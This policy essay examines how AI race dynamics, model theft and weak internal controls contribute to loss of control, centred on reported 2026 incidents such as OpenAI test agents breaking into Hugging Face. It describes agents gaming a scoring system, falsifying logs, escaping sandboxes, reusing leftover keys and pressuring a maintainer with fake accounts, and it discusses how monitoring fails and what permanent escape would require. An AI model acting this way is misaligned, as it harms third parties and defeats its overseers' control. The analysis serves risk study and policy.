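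OpenAI could have found much of this before the July tests, because the agents had often described what they were doing in their chains of thought. But the training runs had begun only in May and June, and the model was already being tested on ExploitGym by June 26. A longer gap between training and testing would have given staff time to review the records and correct the model, but only if they had known what to look for.

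OpenAI could also have checked the test more carefully. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to find and use the message board when OpenAI let them work for longer. A developer with more time might have removed the doubtful tasks or given its agents a safe way to give up. But nobody knew for certain which tasks were impossible, and removing all 198 could have hidden a real jump in ability.

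Extra time can't solve every problem of this kind, because a developer may not know what a model can do until testing it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models now have so many abilities that people can lose track of any one of them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). In July, the danger came from running the test itself. The test environment therefore has to be isolated well enough to contain a more capable model than the developer expects.

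### Similar incidents elsewhere

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had a similar gap in its controls. It said in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that by early September, Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training because of concern about rogue agents.

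The gap may be common. Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, told reporters that developers often run models internally before much safety testing and without their usual safeguards. He called this "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", Gioino reports, but did not name a case. A race could explain why two competitors made the same mistake, by discouraging both from monitoring their tests, but both may also have simply thought of safeguards as something for customers.

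An incident at the UK AI Security Institute is a better check, because the institute is a government body with no models to sell. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test the institute ran in July with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it later replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. A race to release products can't explain why the institute left internet access on, but it might have affected how Anthropic trained the model.

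Some failures come from ordinary mistakes. OpenAI describes a test of its models that an outside company, Irregular, had accidentally connected to the internet. The made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website, so the model attacked the real one. The model didn't need to find a clever way out of the test environment, and a developer with no competitors could easily make the same mistake.

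OpenAI also stopped using a mathematics model internally and rebuilt its safeguards after the model kept escaping its sandbox, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*. OpenAI concluded that it needed to look at where a series of actions was leading, because each action might seem harmless on its own.

These cases show that loss of control can begin without a race, but not how much a race adds to the risk, because nobody has published how many tests each organisation runs or how strictly it controls them. Organisations that monitor their models well may also report more incidents because they notice more.

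### A copy that nobody watches

A developer can't shut down a stolen or leaked copy of its model on someone else's computers, or lock up that copy's weights. In July, OpenAI ended the incident by stopping the tests, shutting down the models and locking up their weights, which was difficult even on its own computers. By July 23 its staff had reported shutting down everything that used this family of models, but on July 29 the company found another version still running.

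If a thief orders a stolen model to attack a hospital, that is malicious use, but the thief controls the model. Loss of control here means that the model does something neither its developer nor the thief intended. For example, a thief might ask the model to find flaws in one company's software, and it might break into several other companies' systems to get help with the task.

Loss of control could be more likely with a stolen copy of a model, because the developer's instructions and control software don't come with the weights. In OpenAI's early experiments after the incident, models taking ExploitGym attacked systems outside the test less than a hundredth as often when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. A thief could write similar instructions, and might want to because an uncontrollable model is not much use to a criminal. But a thief is unlikely to have OpenAI's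 experience of what works, or a team on call at night.

No stolen frontier model is publicly known to have run out of control. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If that happens, one more stolen copy would add little to the danger.

### Capability mistaken for safety

In Hendrycks and colleagues' second scenario, a company in an AI race mistakes general capability gains for progress on safety, and so develops dangerous models sooner.

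*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, later tested whether the field was measuring safety properly. The researchers gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely these scores correlated with the models' results on tests used to measure safety. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models almost always score better on the safety test, and a correlation near 0 means that capability does little to predict the result.

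Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. A company could therefore have raised both scores just by training a larger model. More capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful behaviour in text games (a correlation of about −0.5), and on a test of dangerous knowledge (close to −0.9). Resistance to jailbreaks was not strongly correlated with capability.

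Tests whose scores correlate highly with capability still have some use, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. But if a score rises anyway as models become more capable, a better score is weak evidence that a company has done any safety work. Tests with low or negative correlations are more useful for deciding where extra effort is needed.

The study supports only the first part of the scenario. It shows that people could mistake capability for safety, but not that companies in a race make this mistake more often, or that the mistake led anyone to build dangerous models sooner. Correlations between models also can't show what a particular research project achieved. For example, work aimed at making models more truthful might have had no effect on their other abilities.

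Researchers have since designed tests that separate safety from capability more clearly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) first identifies what a model appears to believe, then checks whether the model contradicts this under pressure to lie. Larger models' apparent beliefs were more accurate, but the models were not more honest. OpenAI's experiment with ChatGPT's instructions and software also separates safety from capability, since it compares how often the same models, under different controls, attack systems outside a test.

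The Hugging Face incident shows how a useful ability can make a model harder to control, though it is not an example of the scenario, because OpenAI did not describe persistence and teamwork as safety features. The persistence that helps an agent finish a difficult task also led agents to keep attacking when they should have given up. The research model learned to work with other agents through an approved tool, and OpenAI believes this led it to do so through unauthorised channels as well.

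### Whether a careful developer would have avoided it

A careful developer would probably have seen some of the same behaviour. Every leading model sometimes cheats to get a reward, and researchers don't know how to train this out completely. The agents also found flaws that the software's makers had missed. In its own test, the UK institute saw dangerous behaviour from a different company's model. If researchers had known how to train out such behaviour, OpenAI's weak controls would have done much less damage.

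But a careful developer would have had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. It could have investigated the message board in May, stopped the test in June, or kept it closed in July until someone understood why agents had taken over an internal service. It could also have run the monitors it already had. None of this required a scientific breakthrough, and OpenAI introduced similar measures within weeks of the incident.

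The technical problem therefore best explains why the agents misbehaved, while OpenAI's organisation best explains why they could continue for so long. This supports the fifth premise for present-day models. With better controls, the incident would probably have been an internal fault that few outsiders heard about, rather than a break-in at another company.

A developer might not have had to slow down to do this, since passing on a warning takes almost no time and the monitors already existed. A company that was not in a hurry might still have failed to connect the reports from different teams. Haste better explains why OpenAI resumed the tests within two days of a takeover, although OpenAI has not given its reasons.

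Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a few clear sentences about staying within the test would have prevented much of the attack.

Controls may also become less effective as models improve. Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if models write down what they are really doing, and research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that they don't always do so. In July the agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scoring system. They also researched ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs it uses for monitoring. If a later model could change those logs, strict controls might not help a developer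 notice misbehaviour.

### Contained incidents and permanent loss of control

The agents in July never became independent of OpenAI. They ran on its computers and stopped when it ended their tests. They tried to deceive an automated scoring system, but OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive people. Hugging Face removed them from its systems before OpenAI knew they were there. These facts support ranking the incident as a deviation, the least severe of Stix and colleagues' three degrees of loss of control.

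But containing an incident does not undo all its effects. Hugging Face can change its passwords, but it can't be sure of erasing every copy of its private code. The clean-up inside OpenAI was also harder than it first appeared. On July 19, after the first model had been stopped, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service.

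To escape control permanently, a model would probably need somewhere to run that its developer could not shut down and a way to keep buying or stealing computing power. It would also have to stay hidden, or defend itself once people noticed. The July agents showed some of the skills this would take, such as stealing passwords and storing data on outside services, but they used them to improve a test score. A model trying to survive might behave very differently.

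The fifth premise is therefore much better supported for contained incidents than for permanent ones. Weak monitoring gave the July agents eleven and a half days, and a more capable model with different aims might use that time to copy itself elsewhere. Nobody has seen this happen outside a test, so estimates of how likely it is depend mostly on judgements about future models. A developer can learn from a contained incident, as OpenAI did when it extended its monitoring, but may not get that chance after a permanent one.

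## How strong the whole chain is and what would weaken it

Each cause in the chain only sometimes leads to the next, so a race could raise the risk of serious misuse by only a very small amount. Nobody has the data to measure the increase, but an example with invented probabilities can show what it depends on.

### Multiplying the links

In a hypothetical year, one developer has a 20% chance of having poor security without a race and a 40% chance with one. The chance that thieves steal its model is 30% if security is poor and 10% if it is good. The chance of serious misuse is 10% if the model is stolen. Without a theft it is still 2%, because people can also misuse the public product.

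| | Without a race | With a race |
|---|---|---|
| Poor security | 20% | 40% |
| Theft | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14% | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 18% |
| Serious misuse | 0.14 × 0.1 + 0.86 × 0.02 = 3.12% | 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 0.02 = 3.44% |

The race doubles the chance of poor security but raises the chance of misuse by only 0.32 percentage points, a relative increase of about a tenth. This rise is the product of three differences in probability: 0.2 for the race's effect on security, 0.2 for the effect of poor security on theft, and 0.08 for the effect of theft on misuse.

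Halving any of these differences halves the result, and if one of them is zero, the race adds no risk by this route. The result can also be negative. If fear of rivals led the developer to guard its model better, and the chance of poor security fell from 20% to 10%, the race would lower the chance of misuse by 0.16 percentage points.

A small increase can still matter if the harm is large enough. If serious misuse would kill a million people, an increase of 0.32 percentage points adds an expected 3,200 deaths a year.

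The branch that leads to loss of control has one fewer link. Suppose a race also raises the chance of weak internal controls from 20% to 40%, and that the chance of a serious loss of control is 3% with weak controls and 1% with strong ones. The race then adds 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 percentage points, to the chance of a serious loss of control. That is more than it adds through theft, even though weak controls make only a modest difference in this example.

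### What the example leaves out

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are still invented.

| Change to the example | Misuse without a race | Misuse with a race | Points the race adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.12% | 3.44% | 0.32 |
| The race also raises misuse without theft from 2% to 3% | 3.12% | 4.26% | 1.14 |
| Four developers instead of one | 5.62% | 6.38% | 0.76 |
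| Ten years instead of one | 27.2% | 29.5% | 2.4 |
| Theft has a 20% chance with poor security, not 30% | 2.96% | 3.12% | 0.16 |

The second row shows a direct effect of the race. A developer in a hurry might weaken the filters on its public product, which helps people who would never steal anything. A small change to the filters adds more risk than the whole route through theft, because that route depends on several uncertain steps. A race also leaves less time for safety research, and this is the only danger included in Gan's model.

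More developers give thieves more targets. The row for four developers assumes that each theft is independent and that several thefts are no worse than one. The ten-year row assumes that the odds of theft stay the same every year, which is unlikely when models are improving and thieves are becoming more capable.

The last row covers a possible common cause. Rapid progress in AI might both make companies hurry and attract more skilled thieves. Hasty companies would then suffer more thefts partly because their models were more valuable. Anyone who compared thefts at hasty and careful companies would overestimate how many thefts better security could prevent.

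### How a theft can feed the race

In the example, the race leads to the theft, but a theft can also intensify the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, that level is 0.5. If the second team steals enough to halve the lead, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If the leader reduces safety partly by cutting security, the next theft becomes easier.

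This loop need not run out of control. If each theft leads on average to 0.3 further thefts (again an invented number), the total is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 and so on, or about 1.4 thefts for every original one. The loop would run out of control only if each theft led on average to at least one more, and even then it would end once the leader had lost its lead.

The loop also requires the theft to narrow the leader's lead. That can happen if a competitor steals the model or a thief publishes the weights, but not if a criminal gang keeps the model to itself. The leader then has to find out about the theft, or at least notice that a rival has caught up. It may respond by tightening its security, as OpenAI reportedly did after accusing DeepSeek of copying its models.

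The thief also learns how far ahead the leader is. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous, but their result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) instead assume that a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. They call the size of this advantage the race's "decisiveness".

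In the model, teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. In a less decisive race, cutting safety gains a team less, so most teams that know where they stand become more careful, while teams that don't know keep taking risks in case the race is close.

Theft tends to produce the dangerous case because it brings two rivals close together and at least one of them knows it. But a lead in the AI race may not do much to determine who wins. In Gan's illustrative example, a year's head start is far from enough to guarantee the prize.

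Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the losers' precautions matter more, partly because the teams that are behind cut the most corners and partly because each team relies on the others to be careful. This version fits theft well, since a thief can steal from a developer in third place.

The Manhattan Project shows how uncertainty about a rival's progress can lead a government to put speed before caution. The physicist Edward Teller privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could check whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The government put speed first, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Yet the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so better information about a rival may not be enough to restore caution.

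### How an incident can slow the race

By contrast, Sam Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

Fortune (2026) reports that, a week after OpenAI announced its involvement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

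In September Amodei gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

This response fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms slow down once the shared danger is high enough. An incident can have this effect just by persuading companies that the danger was higher than they thought, even if it doesn't make the technology more dangerous.

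But people react only to harm they can see. A government that stole a model's weights would try to hide it, and the theft would still narrow the leader's lead. Theft can therefore intensify a race without causing the alarm that might slow it down.

Alarm also doesn't guarantee restraint. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Every developer could sincerely make this offer and the race would still continue, because none of them could check whether the others had slowed down or paused.

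### Limits on speed

A law could slow all the companies at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four ways for the US government to do this, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
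2. **Limits on computing power.** Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. **Older models for research.** Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
4. **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the government requires it to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

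Anthropic's voluntary version of the third option is a 14-day wait. The fourth option is less strict than the standard in aviation, where US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project concedes that even a risk of 1% a month would be very hard to achieve.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The publication rule in the second option solves this problem. If a company has to publish everything it does with its safety allowance, it gains little by using the allowance to improve its models, because its competitors can use the results too.

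Speed limits also weaken the theft branch, because if American companies have less capable models, there is less for anyone to steal or imitate. The AI Futures Project argues that a domestic limit would therefore slow Chinese developers as well. This partly answers the objection that careful companies would give careless ones the lead, but only to the extent that the careless ones depend on copying.

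Under a risk cap, assessors who look only at the danger inside one company may overlook what happens after a rival steals its model. Their estimates also depend partly on judgement, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is cruder but treats every company alike.

All of these limits depend on someone checking that companies keep to them. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff, to verify safety commitments and report incidents. He has committed Anthropic to this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide progress, so evaluators who reported progress quickly would help.

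Evaluators with an employee's access could also create a security risk, because each is another person a thief might bribe or impersonate. A company could reduce this risk by letting evaluators inspect training records and run tests without being able to copy the weights.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Without a law, companies would have to agree on limits among themselves, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both statements appear in a suit by four consumers against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The consumers claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI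 and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for broad protection from antitrust liability so that they could slow down together. The US government has shown little sympathy for the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

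The critics have a point, because companies that can legally agree to delay better products may also find it easier to keep prices high and newcomers out. But keeping newcomers out could also slow the race, since most of the formal models predict less racing when there are fewer firms. Customers might then pay more for a somewhat safer industry. An exemption would be harder to defend if it let existing companies shut out rivals without slowing their own development.

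A full antitrust exemption may not be necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) weighs whether existing law already allows competitors to cooperate on safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. The Lawfare article argues that legal uncertainty, which guidance could address, already discourages AI companies from working together on safety. Gan suggests that regulators could distinguish agreements on safety standards or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

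An agreement about security would probably raise fewer legal problems than an agreement to limit speed. Companies that agree to require two people's approval before anyone copies model weights can still release whatever they like. If a government imposes the rule, competitors don't need to agree on anything.

### Rules on security and internal controls

The newest American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

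The companies have since set dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

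Gan adds that the controls should monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The Accord has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish the audit results. How far it protects model weights will depend on the companies' minimum standards and what they ask the auditors to examine.

State laws are binding but mostly require disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

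| Measure | Is it binding? | What it requires that bears on security | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board review | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A public description of how the company secures unreleased weights, and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
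| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Rules similar to California's and New York's, plus annual independent audits | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Only for companies that sign | A stated goal for which attackers security should stop, and measures to meet it | Published in July 2025 |

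The European code comes closest to a security standard. Signatories have to plan for non-state attackers and dishonest insiders, roughly the range that RAND's SL3 covers. The code also treats a theft of weights as a serious incident in itself, whereas California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The code exempts models less capable than one anybody can already download, which makes sense if stealing such a model adds little danger.

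Disclosure can help if customers, investors or journalists punish a company for weak plans. But a company can comply with a disclosure law by accurately describing poor security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the three state laws transparency legislation and argues that governments should now go further. He wants binding standards for protecting weights, regular attempts by hired testers to break in, and cooperation with the government against the most capable attackers. He also wants outside testing before release, and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

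A binding minimum security standard would weaken the incentive to neglect security during a race. In the earlier invented example, a race raised the chance of theft from 20% to 32% by making security more expensive. If a rule delayed every company equally, most of that extra expense would disappear and the chance of theft would fall back towards 20%. A stricter rule could lower it to 10%, the level the developer would choose if it counted outsiders' losses. Developers in countries without the rule would still have an advantage.

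### What audits and restraint achieve if others keep racing

Gan applies his model of three racing companies to the Accord. He assumes that audits could at best make companies use more of their computing power for safety, because the Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

| Policy | Computing power that racing companies spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
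| No new policy (5% spent on safety) | 50% | 75% |
| Every company spends 10% on safety | 59% | 68% |
| Every company spends 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One company nearly stops capability research | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule on speed (5% spent on safety) | 0.06% | 6% |

Extra safety work helps, but companies use up part of the gain by going faster because each step is now less dangerous. If audits instead make safety research more productive, faster racing also cancels roughly 26% to 34% of the benefit. Rasmussen warned of the same habit in his work on accidents. If every company spends 25% on safety and follows a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

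These figures probably understate how much audits can improve security and internal controls. Gan says his model doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work, and it leaves out theft. An auditor who had noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its cybersecurity tests could have helped prevent the July break-in without changing how fast any company trained its models.

One company's restraint achieves about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Its two rivals also slow down somewhat, but they might not respond to a smaller slowdown. In Gan's model, a slight slowdown by one of three companies leads the others to slow down only if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's own example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much,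 so the rivals don't react to a slight slowdown.

### Sharing findings

In Gan's paper, full sharing would lead companies to choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, even though nobody had set a limit. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would take into account all the danger its own research added.

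Gan presents this as an ideal case. A company that published its findings a few months late would have a head start for those months, and keeping some research private would bring back part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings, and his model leaves out this effect.

The model also leaves out people who want to misuse AI. Publishing every capability finding would remove much of the reason for theft, because thieves could get the same knowledge legally, but criminals and terrorists could get it too. If publication helped them as much as a theft does in the worked example, the chance of serious misuse would be 10%, compared with 3.44% in a race where findings stay secret. The real effect would probably be smaller, because published findings don't include the weights, and most criminals couldn't afford to train a frontier model from the findings.

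Companies could share safety findings and security warnings with much less danger. If one developer learns that its agents have escaped through a flaw in software that other developers also use, it can warn them so that they can repair the flaw before their own agents find it. They would have to keep the warning private until the software's maker released a fix, because attackers could also exploit the flaw.
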